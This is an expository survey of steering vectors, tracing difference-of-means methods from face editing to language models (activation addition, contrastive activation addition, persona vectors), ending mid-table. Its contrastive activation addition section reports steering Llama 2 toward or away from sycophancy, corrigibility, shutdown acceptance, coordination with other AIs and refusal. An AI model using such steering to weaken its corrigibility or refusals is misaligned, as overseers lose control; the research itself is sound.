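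Where labels were missing, Upchurch and colleagues ranked photographs by the cosine between each photograph's activations and those of the face to be edited. This can match attributes that nobody has labelled, if the network represents them strongly enough to affect the ranking. They don't discuss a possible drawback. The smiling faces whose activations are closest to those of an unsmiling face are likely to have the faintest smiles, so the vector may be too short.

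Matching cannot remove a confounder present in every available photograph, and it shrinks the sets. Upchurch and colleagues dropped all the women from their comparison with AEGAN because the photographs were so unevenly divided by sex. They also had to align the faces, because their network's activations depend on where features appear in the picture. Without alignment, the moustaches would affect different entries of the activation vector and would not add up in the average.

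### Removing the overlap afterwards

Erogullari and colleagues left the sets unchanged and corrected the vectors. They adjusted all the attribute directions together, using an objective with one term that kept each direction close to its original fit and another that penalised any pair of directions not at right angles. The new necktie direction added a necktie with much less of the moustache and the eyeglasses.

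In a controlled test, they printed a timestamp on 40% of the photographs of blond people and 0.5% of the others, and trained a network to recognise blond hair, expecting it to rely on the timestamp. They also put a white box on 50% of the photographs with a timestamp and 10% of those without. By the formula, the timestamp vector contains 0.4 of the box. It also contains some blond hair, since timestamps were 80 times as common on blond people. When they removed the timestamp direction from the network's activations, accuracy on ordinary photographs fell sharply. When they removed the adjusted direction instead, the network did well on photographs with and without timestamps.

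The method assumes that the vectors for different attributes should be at right angles. That assumption is correct in the case worked out above, where the cosine of 0.82 came entirely from the dataset. But it may be useful for a network to represent related attributes, such as a smile and raised cheeks, with similar vectors, and the penalty removes that overlap too. The penalty also applies only to attributes that have their own direction, so an unlabelled confounder like brightness would remain in the vectors. And right angles don't guarantee that each vector isolates its attribute, as the side effects reported by Ong and colleagues showed.

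### Sampling error

So far the noise has averaged out exactly. In a finite sample it doesn't. Let v be the vector that unlimited data would give and v̂ the one computed from n₊ positive and n₋ negative examples. The variance of an average of n independent numbers is the variance of one of them divided by n. Adding this up over all the entries, and over both sets, gives the expected squared distance between v̂ and v:

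E‖v̂ − v‖² = tr Σ₊ / n₊ + tr Σ₋ / n₋.

Σ₊ and Σ₋ are the within-class covariances, tables of how the entries vary together among examples with the same label. Only their traces matter here. The trace is the sum of the variances of the separate entries, including variation due to other attributes, so more varied examples give a noisier vector.

If activations have 4,096 entries, each with a variance of 1 within each set, and the true vector has length 10, then 100 examples in each set give an expected squared error of 4,096/100 + 4,096/100, or about 82. In so many dimensions, a random error is almost at right angles to the true vector, so the computed vector's squared length is about 100 + 82, or 182. The cosine between the computed vector and the true one is then about 10/√182, or 0.74. With 1,000 examples in each set, the expected squared error falls to about 8 and the cosine rises to about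 0.96.

The error in a difference of means is largest in the directions where representations vary most. If it were spread evenly over all directions, a cosine of 0.74 might do little harm, since random directions hardly changed the scores in Ong and colleagues' experiments. Part of the error arises because chance splits attributes unevenly between the two sets. If half of all examples have an attribute, its share will differ between two sets of 100 by about 0.07 (one standard deviation). With Radford and colleagues' three examples per set, the figure is 0.41.

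With all of CelebA, the chance error is about 0.002, so the weight of −0.13 for "male" is too large to be due to chance. Adding photographs chosen in the same way would make the estimate of this weight more precise but would not remove it. A larger sample reduces only chance imbalances, not systematic ones.

Replicating photographs makes the average somewhat noisier, because copies add no new information. When White balanced open and closed mouths among the smiling faces, the 12% with closed mouths had to count as much as the 36% with open ones. If both groups vary equally, the average is as noisy as one from three quarters as many photographs. The extra noise is negligible with about 97,000 smiling faces but would matter with 100.

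### Why matched pairs need fewer examples

If the examples come in pairs, one with the attribute and one without, the difference of means equals the average of the differences within the pairs. The pairing itself changes nothing in the calculation, and anyone who shuffled the pairs afterwards would get the same vector. What helps is that the two members of a pair were chosen to be alike. They share much of their noise, and the shared part disappears in the subtraction. With C for the covariance between the two members of a pair, the expected squared error for n pairs is

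(tr Σ₊ + tr Σ₋ − 2 tr C) / n.

If each entry in the example above has a covariance of 0.9 between the members of a pair, the difference has a variance of 1 + 1 − 1.8 = 0.2 per entry instead of 2. The expected squared error for 100 pairs is then 0.2 × 4,096/100, or about 8, the same as for 1,000 unpaired examples a side. White's conference visitors are an extreme case, since one pair of photographs of the same person was enough for a usable vector. If the members of each pair are unrelated, C is zero and pairing gives no advantage.

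*A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) points out that in the ideal case, where every pair differs by exactly the same shift, the average difference equals that shift. A rival method that looks for the direction in which the differences vary most would find no direction in this case, because the differences don't vary.

Real pairs fall short of this, and Braun (2026) measured by how much in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*. Braun used Llama 2-7B-Chat, an open-weight model from Meta, and 36 sets of questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. The two texts in each pair had the same question, but one had an answer that showed the behaviour and the other had an answer that didn't. For each set, Braun computed a reference vector from 500 pairs and compared it with vectors from smaller random samples, 25 of each size.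 For most behaviours, the cosine similarity with the reference vector exceeded 0.9 with 100 pairs and 0.95 with 150.

These figures slightly overstate how close the estimates are to the true vector, because the 500 reference pairs include the smaller samples and have sampling error of their own. Under the error formula, a cosine of 0.90 with the reference at 100 pairs corresponds to about 0.87 with the true vector, and 0.95 at 150 pairs corresponds to about 0.93. Behaviours whose pairs differed in more consistent directions needed fewer pairs to produce a stable vector.

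### When effects do not add up

The additive model assumes that an attribute contributes the same vector whatever else is in the example. Suppose instead that attributes A and B interact, so that having both adds a further vector w:

h = c + a u(A) + b u(B) + ab w + ε.

The right displacement for adding A is now u(A) for an input without B and u(A) + w for an input with it. If a share p of each set has B, the difference of means is u(A) + pw, so balancing removes u(B) but leaves a fraction of w. If A shifts some entry by 2 in examples without B and by 6 in examples with it, and half the examples have B, the vector shifts that entry by 4. This is the correct average, but it is too much for inputs without B and too little for inputs with it. If the two shifts were −3 and +3, that entry of the vector would be zero, although A changes it in every example.

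The average also depends on p, the share of B in the examples used to compute the vector. If most of those examples lack B, the vector will give the wrong displacement for inputs that mostly have B, even if both sets were perfectly balanced.

Upchurch and colleagues ran into a problem with averaging when they filled in the missing middles of faces. When they averaged over too many photographs, the result was a nose with two tips, because some people faced left and others right, and the position of the nose depends on which way the head is turned. Both sets contained the same people, so the cause was not an imbalance in attributes. With too few photographs, the filled-in region didn't match the age and skin tone of the rest of the face, so they compromised on a hundred neighbours. Choosing neighbours for each face thus removes confounders and also averages the effect over examples that resemble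 the face being edited. *IDEEA* (2026) applies a similar idea to language models by sorting activations into clusters and choosing the direction according to the input.

Interactions aren't always an obstacle, and whether an effect counts as an interaction depends on how we list the attributes. In *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave language models three months and had them supply a fourth. For example, if a conference runs from January to March, and that is as long as from May to the missing month, the answer is July. None of the three given months determines the answer by itself. They ran all 12 × 12 × 12 = 1,728 combinations and split the activation at the last token into an overall mean, a term for each month, a term for each pair of months and a term for all three together. These terms add up exactly to the activation,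 and every term except the mean averages to zero over each of the months it depends on.

Among all the prompts in which the first two months are, for example, two months apart, each of the three months takes every value equally often. The terms for single months and the terms that involve the third month therefore average to zero, leaving only the overall mean and the average contribution of the interval. Subtracting the averages for two different intervals thus gives a vector for only the change of interval. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, adding this vector moved the model towards the correspondingly later month, most effectively in layers 15 to 17. From layer 18 on, vectors for the answer itself worked better.

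The interval is an interaction between single months, so a vector for "the first month is January" would contain none of it, but a difference of means between prompts grouped by interval picks it up as an ordinary attribute. The experiment achieved perfect balance by covering every combination of three variables with twelve values each, which took 1,728 prompts. Each further variable of that size would multiply the number by twelve.

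### The conditions

A difference of means gives the contribution of the intended attribute, and only that, under four conditions:

- Every other attribute is equally common in the positive and the negative set, including attributes that nobody has labelled.
- The labels, or the operation that creates the contrast, depend on the intended attribute and not on something that tends to accompany it.
- The sets are large enough, or the pairs similar enough, for the sampling error to be small compared with the length of the vector.
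- The attribute shifts the representation by about the same vector in all the examples, and in the inputs to be steered.

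## How the method reached language models

Researchers first built encoders and decoders for text so they could edit sentences the way Larsen and colleagues had edited faces. Starting in 2022, they applied the same subtraction to existing language models, which have no such encoder or decoder.

### Sentence autoencoders

A text autoencoder compresses a sentence into one latent vector and generates a sentence from that vector. Because the decoder generates one word at a time, it can often predict the next word from the previous ones. It may therefore learn during training to ignore the latent vector, in which case adding a sentiment vector would not change the output.

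Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Regularized Autoencoders*, ran into this problem when they tried an ordinary variational autoencoder on text. Their own model avoided it by training a generator to produce latent vectors like the encoder's, against a critic network trained to tell the two apart. They generated a million sentences and used a parser to find each one's main verb, subject and modifier. To change "sleeping" to "walking", they subtracted the mean latent vector of the sentences whose main verb was "sleeping" and added the mean for "walking". For this arithmetic they cited Radford and colleagues, who had used averaged latent vectors to put glasses on a picture of a woman.

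Across six target words, the change succeeded in 70% to 92% of sentences, with "several" the lowest and "man" the highest. The scoring was lenient, because Zhao and colleagues decoded each altered vector 100 times with some randomness and counted a success if any of the 100 sentences showed the change. If each attempt had only a 2% chance, 100 independent attempts would produce at least one success 87% of the time. The rest of the sentence also tended to change. For example, a man "sleeping and clapping on balloons" became a man "clapping and walking dogs". The researchers also reported switching sentiment in 73% and 82% of reviews with two versions of their model, but they used separate decoders for positive and negative text instead of subtracting averages.

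In *Towards Generating Long and Coherent Text with Multi-Level Latent Variable Models*, Shen, Celikyilmaz and colleagues (2019) extended the method to reviews of several sentences. Their decoder computed a plan for each sentence before generating its words, which made it rely more on the latent vector. They subtracted the mean latent vector of negative Yelp reviews from that of positive ones, and added the difference to the latent vectors of 1,000 other negative reviews. A classifier with 94.2% accuracy on ordinary reviews labelled 83.4% of the altered reviews positive.

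That figure measures only sentiment, and the researchers acknowledged that the altered reviews did not fully keep their content. In their example, a disappointed customer's review of a vegetarian-friendly restaurant became an enthusiastic review of its pork belly. This would count as a success under the classifier, although the vector failed to isolate sentiment.

One obstacle was that ordinary training doesn't require similar sentences to have similar latent vectors. In *Educating Text Autoencoders* (2020), Shen, Mueller and colleagues proved that a sufficiently powerful autoencoder can reconstruct its training sentences equally well however it matches them to latent vectors. If the matching is arbitrary, positive sentences need not differ from negative ones in any consistent direction, in which case subtracting their averages gives nothing useful.

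To fix this, they deleted about 30% of the words at random before encoding each sentence, and trained the decoder to restore the original. Two sentences that share most of their words can look the same after the deletions, so the decoder sometimes restores the wrong one. These mistakes add least to the training loss when the two sentences have neighbouring latent vectors, so training moves those vectors closer together.

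Shen and colleagues computed a tense vector from 100 past-tense and 100 present-tense sentences, not matched in pairs. Adding or subtracting it changed the tense of 50.3% of test sentences, compared with 9.7% for the same kind of autoencoder trained without deletions. They made a sentiment vector the same way and tried three coefficients. In the table, overlap is the BLEU score, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many word sequences the output shares with the original. Perplexity measures how improbable the output is under another language model, so lower values mean more natural text.

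| Training | Coefficient | Sentiment switched | Overlap | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without deletions | 1 | 7.2% | 86.0 | 33.7 |
| Without deletions | 1.5 | 25.1% | 59.6 | 59.5 |
| Without deletions | 2 | 57.5% | 27.4 | 139.8 |
| With deletions | 1 | 36.2% | 40.9 | 40.0 |
| With deletions | 1.5 | 73.6% | 18.2 | 54.1 |
| With deletions | 2 | 91.8% | 7.3 | 61.8 |

Reaching 91.8% meant losing almost everything else in the sentence. With a coefficient of 1, "the food is entirely tasteless and slimy" became "the food is tremendous and fresh", but with a coefficient of 2 it became "the food is gigantic". Switching sentiment requires replacing words, so some overlap has to be lost, but an overlap score of 7.3 means that little of the original remained.

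For a given loss of content, training with deletions seems to have made the sentences more natural without switching many more of them. At an overlap of about 27, the autoencoder trained without deletions switched 57.5% of sentences. Interpolating between the table's rows for the autoencoder trained with deletions gives about 58% at the same overlap, with a perplexity near 50 instead of 140.

### One optimised vector per sentence

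OpenAI trained GPT-2 to continue text, so it has no encoder that turns a sentence into one latent vector. In *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022) extracted such vectors from the smallest GPT-2, which has 12 layers, without changing its weights. For each sentence, they added a random vector to the model's activations and adjusted that vector by gradient descent to make the sentence as probable as possible. Given the finished vector and a start-of-text marker, the model generated the sentence.

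The layer mattered a great deal. Adding the vector in layer 6 at only the first token gave an average BLEU score of 99.8, almost perfect recovery. Adding it to the word vectors that enter the first layer gave 34, and adding it just before the output gave 7, even though the researchers added it at every token in both cases.

A vector may simply store its sentence, so near-perfect recovery doesn't show that the vectors are arranged by meaning. *Harnessing the Latent Space* (Subramani, 2026) recounts an earlier experiment on an older type of network, in which vectors of this kind could store up to 28 randomly chosen tokens almost perfectly. For averaging, it matters more whether the same sentence always gets a similar vector. Subramani and colleagues ran the optimisation eight times per sentence from different random starts. The eight vectors landed close together and away from those of other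 sentences, and their mean still produced the sentence, with a BLEU score of 99.4. If they had been scattered, they would have added noise to every average.

The remaining steps were the same as with faces. The researchers took the difference between the mean optimised vectors of 100 positive and 100 negative Yelp sentences, and added multiples of it to the vector of a new sentence. "The desserts were very bland" was unchanged at coefficients of 0.5 and 1, and became "the desserts were very tasty" at 1.5 and 2. In the other direction, "the taste is excellent!" was also unchanged at 1. It turned into repetitions of "bitter taste" at 1.5, and became "the taste is unpleasant" at 2.

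The values 1.5 and 2 come from illustrations and are not general thresholds. The sudden switch has a more general cause, which is that the model always chose the most probable next word. Raising the probability of "tasty" therefore had no visible effect until it exceeded that of "bland". Hou and colleagues could make a smile grow in steps of 0.1, but a sentence has no intermediate stage between the two words.

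On the full Yelp test, the method performed about as well as sentence autoencoders, including the one trained with deletions, and remained competitive with only 10 examples per side. It needed no training on reviews, but it required a separate optimisation for every sentence, including each one to be edited.

### The cheese vector

In 2023 Ulisse Mini, Alexander Turner and colleagues steered a network without optimising any vectors. Their study, *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, used a network trained by reinforcement learning to move a mouse through a maze to a piece of cheese. They ran it on a maze with the cheese and on the same maze without it, then subtracted the second set of activations from the first. The walls and the mouse were the same in both inputs, so their contributions cancelled, much as the people did when White subtracted each photograph from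 a blurred copy of it.

Subtracting the "cheese vector" while the network ran made the mouse ignore the cheese. Another vector drew the mouse to the top-right corner, and the researchers could apply both at once. The network chooses moves rather than producing pictures or sentences, and it has no separate decoder. The experiment therefore suggested that people could steer a network through its ordinary activations, even if nobody had designed it for editing.

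### Activation addition

Several of the same researchers then tried the idea on GPT-2-XL. Turner and colleagues call the method activation addition, and it has five steps:

1. Choose two prompts that differ in the intended attribute, such as "Love" and "Hate", and pad the shorter one until both have the same number of tokens.
2. Run the model on each prompt and record the activations that enter a chosen layer.
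3. Subtract the second prompt's activations from the first's, position by position.
4. Multiply the result by a coefficient.
5. Run the model on the user's prompt up to the same layer, add the result to the activations at the start of the prompt, and let the model continue.

Adding the "Love" minus "Hate" vector changed GPT-2-XL's continuation of "I hate you because" from an insult to "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever".

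This is a difference of means with one example in each set. Radford and colleagues had found such differences unstable with faces, so the result depends heavily on choosing a pair that differs in little besides the attribute. Adding the activations for "Love" alone worked poorly, but subtracting those for "Hate", or even those for a blank space, helped. The additive model suggests that this is because the constant c stays in the vector without a subtraction, so a coefficient of 5 adds five more copies of it.

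The strongest result was for weddings. The researchers subtracted the activations for a blank from those for "weddings" and tried adding the resulting vector at each layer of GPT-2-XL. At the best layer, over 90% of the model's continuations contained a wedding-related word, compared with about 2% without steering. For a range of other topics, with GPT-3.5 as the judge, steering raised the share of on-topic continuations by only 5 to 20 percentage points, except for "art", which showed no such increase.

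Turner and colleagues also found that the wedding vector made text about weddings more predictable to the model while leaving unrelated text about as predictable as before. They measured this at layer 16, but the vector produced the most wedding words at layer 6. In an earlier test, adding it before layer 9 made sentences about the shipping industry noticeably less predictable. No single setting achieved both the 90% and the lack of side effects.

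For toxicity, the researchers used 1,000 prompts that tend to elicit offensive text and had an automatic service score the continuations. For sentiment, they asked the model to continue film reviews and counted how often the continuation had the opposite sentiment. They tested two Meta models, OPT (2022, 6.7 billion parameters) and LLaMA-3 (2024, 8 billion parameters). Each cell shows the value without steering, then with it.

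| Test | Model | Result | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | OPT | 0.134 → 0.112 | 8.9 → 13.8 |
| Toxicity | LLaMA-3 | 0.114 → 0.108 | 6.3 → 6.7 |
| Positive to negative | OPT | 17.5% → 43.2% | 9.0 → 24.2 |
| Positive to negative | LLaMA-3 | 13.8% → 26.8% | 5.8 → 8.6 |
| Negative to positive | OPT | 44.5% → 56.4% | 9.4 → 21.0 |
| Negative to positive | LLaMA-3 | 41.7% → 66.9% | 6.1 → 15.2 |

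Steering reduced toxicity by 16% in OPT and by 5% in LLaMA-3. It had larger effects on sentiment, but the text became less fluent in every test. Turner and colleagues claim the best result to date for turning negative reviews positive, but that result comes from LLaMA-3. On OPT, where they could compare methods on the same model, a method that adjusts the model's output probabilities succeeded 62.4% of the time, compared with 56.4% for activation addition. The text from the probability-based method was much less fluent, with a perplexity of 67.

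These results show that one pair of prompts can steer a language model. But the models are small and old by 2026 standards, so the results are weak evidence of how well the method works on current ones.

The researchers were open about failures, which they listed in the blog post that first announced the method:

- After about an hour of trying, they had no vector that made the model speak French. The pair "Je m'appelle" and "My name is" made it write about an animal called an "appelle".
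- A pair meant to make the model follow the word "goose" with a special phrase produced gibberish.
- "Anger" minus "Calm" made the model angry, but the lower-case version had little effect, although its vector was of comparable length.
- At a coefficient of 100, a vector from two sentences about weddings broke the model's grammar. "Anger" minus "Calm" still gave readable text at 2,000, and the researchers could not explain the difference.

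The French attempt illustrates the risk of using a single pair. The vector evidently carried something specific to the word "appelle", which averaging over many French and English sentences would have diluted. The published successes were also selected, since Turner and colleagues tried various pairs until they found ones that worked and printed the best of three continuations for each. They had not examined effects on reasoning. A user also still has to choose the layer and the coefficient.

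Turner and colleagues cite Larsen and White for the smile vector, which they call the most famous case of steering an image generator, and the blog post reproduces White's row of faces with a growing smile. They knew of the earlier work and saw the resemblance, but the citation doesn't show that they got the idea from it, and their own maze experiment is the closer predecessor.

### What differs from images

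An image decoder is trained to decode latent vectors, but GPT-2's layers are not trained to process activations that include part of another prompt's activation. Turner and colleagues were surprised that the model could combine activations from different prompts.

Vector length also matters differently in GPT-2 than in White's decoder, which failed on latent vectors that were too short or too long. GPT-2 rescales activations to a standard length before each attention and feed-forward block, so adding a long steering vector shrinks the original activation's share of the input rather than making the input unusually long. With a coefficient of 10, the "Anger" minus "Calm" vector was nearly ten times as long as the activations it was added to, so later layers received mostly the steering vector at those positions. The model could still use the rest of the prompt because the other positions kept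 their own activations.

The position at which the vector is added also affects the result. When the researchers added a wedding vector at the start, middle or end of a prompt, the continuations contained an average of 0.70, 0.81 and 0.87 wedding words, respectively. Adding it at the end had the strongest effect but produced broken sentences. The model computes the next word directly from the activation at the last token, so after "I went up to my friend and said" it favoured words such as "party" and "ceremony", which fit after "wedding" but not after "said". When the vector is added earlier, attention can carry the topic to later tokens, and the next word can still fit the grammar.

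The best layer varies too. It was halfway through the model for the vectors Subramani and colleagues optimised, but an eighth of the way through for the wedding vector.

A language model reads its own output as it writes, so one steered word can change everything after it, even if the researcher adds the vector only to the prompt. This also makes it harder to check whether the vector changed only the intended attribute. Researchers can compare an edited face or review with the original, but activation addition steers a continuation that doesn't exist yet, so they have to compare many steered continuations with many unsteered ones.

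### Who was first

In their blog post, Turner's group claimed to be the first to steer language models by adding activation vectors found without optimisation. Looking back on the 2022 work, Subramani claims that it was the first to show concept steering at inference time (while a finished model runs) and that it introduced both the term "steering vector" and difference-of-means steering.

These claims are compatible because Subramani and colleagues steered sentiment with a difference of means but needed gradient descent to find the vectors they averaged. The later claim is still too broad. As Turner and colleagues note, the Plug and Play Language Model had already steered a trained model towards chosen attributes in 2020, using a classifier to adjust its activations as it generated text. Sentence autoencoders had also switched sentiment with a fixed vector. The claim is more accurate if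 it covers only fixed vectors for an attribute, added inside a language model that was not trained for editing.

The 2022 vector was an average of optimised vectors, and the 2023 vector came from ordinary activations on only one pair of prompts. Inference-time intervention and contrastive activation addition, also from 2023, averaged ordinary activations over many examples.

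## Computing and adding a vector in a language model

Researchers who steer language models now usually average over tens or hundreds of examples, rather than using one pair of prompts as in activation addition. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) lists several more elaborate methods but still builds its own vectors as a difference of means. Researchers using a difference of means have to choose the examples, the tokens at which to read the activations, the layer, the coefficient, and the place to add the vector. Two widely copied procedures, contrastive activation addition and persona vectors, differ in these choices.

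### Contrastive activation addition

Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, replaced the single pair with between 290 and 1,000 pairs per behaviour. (Later papers often cite this work as Rimsky et al., because its first author has published under both names.) They steered the 7 and 13 billion parameter versions of Llama 2 Chat on seven behaviours, including sycophancy (agreeing with the user at the expense of the truth), corrigibility (accepting correction by humans) and myopic reward (preferring a small reward now to a larger one later).

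The two texts in each pair contain the same multiple-choice question but end with different answers. For example, a question asks whether the model consents to a change that would make it use more slang, with A for consenting and B for not consenting. The positive text ends with the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour, and the negative text ends with the other letter. The researchers record the activation at the letter in both texts, subtract the negative text's activation from the positive text's, and average the differences over all pairs.

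This kind of transformer computes each activation from the current token and the ones before it, so the two texts have identical activations at every token before the letter. The letter can still be a confounder. If A is the answer that shows the behaviour in a fraction p of the questions, then A makes up a fraction p of the positive set and 1 − p of the negative set. The vector therefore contains 2p − 1 times the difference between "A" and "B", which is 0.2 times that difference when p = 0.6.

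Panickssery and colleagues checked whether a single letter can represent sycophancy by letting the model continue after each letter. It typically went on to justify the answer, so the activation at the letter seems to represent more than the letter itself.

To choose a layer, they added the vector at each layer in turn, with coefficients of −1 and 1, and measured the effect on 50 held-out questions. Layer 13 worked best in the smaller model, and layer 14 or 15 usually worked best in the larger one. The table gives results for the larger model, steered at layer 13. Each cell is the average probability that the model assigned to the answer showing the behaviour. The last two columns use a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) that tells the model to show the behaviour. The bottom row is calculated from the others.

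| Behaviour | Vector subtracted | No vector | Vector added | Prompt only | Prompt and vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination with other AIs | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| Corrigibility | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Hallucination | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.87 |
| Myopic reward | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Survival instinct | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.78 |
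| Sycophancy | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Refusal | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Average | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.80 |

On average, adding the vector had about the same effect as the written instruction, and the two together did more than either alone. The exception was sycophancy, whose vector slightly lowered the probability. The name "survival instinct" is misleading because adding this vector makes the model more willing to be switched off. The matching system prompt says that the model is happy to be turned off, and the scoring guide for written answers gives the highest mark for accepting shutdown.

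A vector's effect on the probability of an answer letter is a poor guide to its effect on written answers, which GPT-4 scored from 0 to 10. In the 7-billion-parameter model, adding the sycophancy vector lowered the probability of the sycophantic letter from 0.69 to 0.62 but raised the sycophancy score of written answers from 0.58 to 1.26. Adding the refusal vector raised the probability of the refusal letter from 0.74 to 0.89 but left the refusal score of written answers unchanged at 4.62.

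### Persona vectors

Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025 to control character traits such as sycophancy or a tendency to make things up. Their procedure gives the model opposed instructions and lets it write the examples itself. Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, describe the steps:

1. Write five pairs of system prompts, with one prompt in each pair inducing the trait and the other suppressing it.
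2. Write 20 questions whose answers are likely to reveal the trait.
3. Have the model answer every question under every prompt, which gives 200 responses.
4. Average the activations over all the tokens of each response.
5. Subtract the mean for the suppressing prompts from the mean for the inducing prompts.

*Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (2026) gives an example of such a pair, "Respond like a strategic planner" and "Do not plan or outline". According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the whole extraction can run automatically from just a plain-language description of the trait.

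A model doesn't always follow its system prompt, so some responses end up in the wrong set. These are wrong labels in the additive model, and they shorten the vector. To filter them out, *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) has a second model score every response from 0 to 100 for the trait, and keeps a pair only if the positive response scores at least 50 and the negative one scores below 50.

These examples are closer than multiple-choice pairs to how the vector will be used, because the activations come from the model writing in the relevant manner. But the two responses to a question differ in nearly every word, so less of their noise cancels in the subtraction, and other differences between them, such as length or tone, can enter the vector.

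Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, used this kind of data to steer Llama-3.1-8B on 50 behaviours. For personality traits, steering scored 90.8 out of 100 for showing the trait, compared with 87.9 for a written instruction. For imitating public figures such as Marie Curie, steering scored 51.4 and a written instruction scored 89.1. Bas and Novak suggest that a vector can strengthen a disposition but does not easily supply the biographical knowledge an imitation needs.

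### Mean-centring and the negative set

Some attributes have no obvious opposite. Fantasy stories, for example, are easy to collect, but it is hard to decide what should go in the negative set. Steering with only the mean activation of the positive examples works badly because the vector still contains the constant c, a large offset that all activations share. Adding "Love" alone worked badly for the same reason.

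Suppose the positive examples have activations (3, 1) and (5, 3), with mean (4, 2), and the negative examples have (1, 1) and (3, 3), with mean (2, 2). The difference of means is v = (2, 0). The second entry has nothing to do with the attribute, but it is 2 in the positive mean and 0 in v. If we add 20 to the second entry of all four activations, v stays the same, but the positive mean becomes (4, 22), and its cosine similarity with v falls from 0.89 to 0.18.

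In *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023) estimated the offset by averaging activations over a sample of general text, and subtracted it from the positive mean. To see what each vector represented, they listed the tokens whose output vectors had the largest dot products with it. In GPT-2-XL, the raw means for fantasy, science fiction and sports stories all gave the same five words: "unthinkable", "enormous", "massive", "immense" and "fateful". After mean-centring, the fantasy list included "enchanted" and "magical", and the sports list included "victorious" and "cheering".

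They also measured the effect of centring on six simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital or translating a word into French, in the six-billion-parameter model GPT-J. They averaged activations over prompts that contained worked examples of a task, then added the result to the activations on prompts without examples. At layer 15, the model answered 29.2% of questions correctly with the raw mean and 45.7% with the centred mean. Most of the gain came from the capitals and French translation tasks, and centring did not help at every layer.

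The negative set can even include the positive examples. If a share q of a dataset has the attribute, the mean of the whole dataset is q times the positive mean plus (1 − q) times the negative mean. Therefore

positive mean − overall mean = (1 − q)(positive mean − negative mean).

The vector has the same direction as before but a different length. In the toy example, q is 1/2 and the overall mean is (3, 2), so the vector is (1, 0) instead of (2, 0).

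Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, used this kind of negative set for models that write out long chains of reasoning. They wanted vectors for habits such as backtracking, where the model abandons one approach and tries another, but had no matched chains that differed only in the habit. They collected 500 chains, had GPT-4o label the passages that showed each habit, and subtracted the mean over the full dataset from the mean over the labelled passages. They rescaled every vector to the length of the mean activation, so the factor 1 − q made no difference. On 50 new tasks, adding a vector made the habit more frequent and subtracting it made the habit less frequent. This is evidence that such a negative set works, but not that it works as well as a matched one.

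The formula doesn't apply when the general text comes from elsewhere. For instance, a vector computed from fantasy stories and general text captures the difference between stories and other writing as well as the fantasy genre. Jorgensen and colleagues' attempts to make GPT-2 less toxic show how much the positive examples matter. Using ordinary non-toxic comments as the positive set reduced toxicity without making the text much more cheerful. Replacing them with "loving" text written by GPT-3.5 reduced toxicity further and made the text more positive.

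### Which tokens to read

With multiple-choice pairs, the choice of which tokens to take activations from has little effect on the vector's direction. The two texts in a pair differ only in the last token, the answer letter, so averaging the activation difference over all T tokens gives the difference at that letter divided by T. With other data, the choice can determine whether the vector works.

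Reading only the last token of longer texts is also common. *Persona Non Grata* (2026) does this with 200 pairs of sentences per personality trait, matched for length, topic and sentence structure. *SYNC* (2026) instead averages over the response, on the grounds that a persona belongs to the whole response and not to any one token. *Persona Matters* (2026) computes one vector from the average over the prompt, one from the last token of the prompt and one from the average over the response, and uses the third.

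Kirtane and Huang (2026), in *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning*, compared vectors averaged over all tokens with vectors taken from the last token. They gave Llama-3.1-8B six worked maths problems in English followed by a question in another language. Their language vector was the mean activation for texts with questions in that language minus the mean for the English versions. Across 12 languages, the model answered 61.0% of questions correctly without steering, 65.9% with the all-token vector, and 59.9% with the last-token vector.

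Kirtane and Huang suggest that the last token is often punctuation or otherwise unrepresentative. Judging by their data, a more specific reason may be that the two texts in each pair ended almost identically, because the worked reasoning was in English in both and the answer to a maths problem is the same number in any language. The difference between the languages was therefore mostly in earlier tokens. Panickssery and colleagues' pairs differ only in the last token. It makes sense to read activations at the tokens where the two sets differ in the attribute.

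When a habit comes and goes within a text, the tokens to average over must be chosen more precisely. Venhoff and colleagues averaged activations over up to ten tokens for each labelled passage, starting with the token just before it, because the model must already have begun to switch approach by then.

### Averaging, and how many examples suffice

When responses vary in length, the averaging method determines how much each one counts. If we average within each response and then across responses, as *Persona Vectors* does, a response of 20 tokens counts as much as one of 500. If we pool all the tokens instead, the long response counts 25 times as much, and the vector mostly reflects the longer responses.

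One or two hundred pairs seem to be enough for most attributes. Braun's vectors were nearly stable with that many, although Braun used 250 by default. *VSPO* (2026) measured the effect on the output instead of stability. For a vector meant to make answers more expert, scores rose quickly over the first 100 to 150 pairs and then levelled off.

Fewer examples can be enough for a strong contrast. *To Reason but Not to Stop* (2026) examined reasoning models with many of their weights removed to save memory. Such models often keep reasoning without ever finishing. Steering raised the share of programming problems that one of them finished from 34.2% to between 52.9% and 57.6%, and 50 examples per class worked about as well as 100 or the full set.

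More examples may also allow a larger coefficient. Bas and Novak found that a "vegan" persona vector from a small dataset worked best at low coefficients, while vectors from larger datasets kept improving as the coefficient rose and degraded the text only at higher values. This may be because the coefficient multiplies the sampling error along with the true vector. In the earlier example of 4,096 entries and a true vector of length 10, the error has a length of about 9 with 100 examples per set and about 3 with 1,000. A coefficient of 5 increases these lengths to about 45 and 14.

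### The layer

Researchers mostly steer somewhere in the middle of the network, but the best layer depends on the attribute as well as the model.

| Attribute | Model | Layer | Share of depth |
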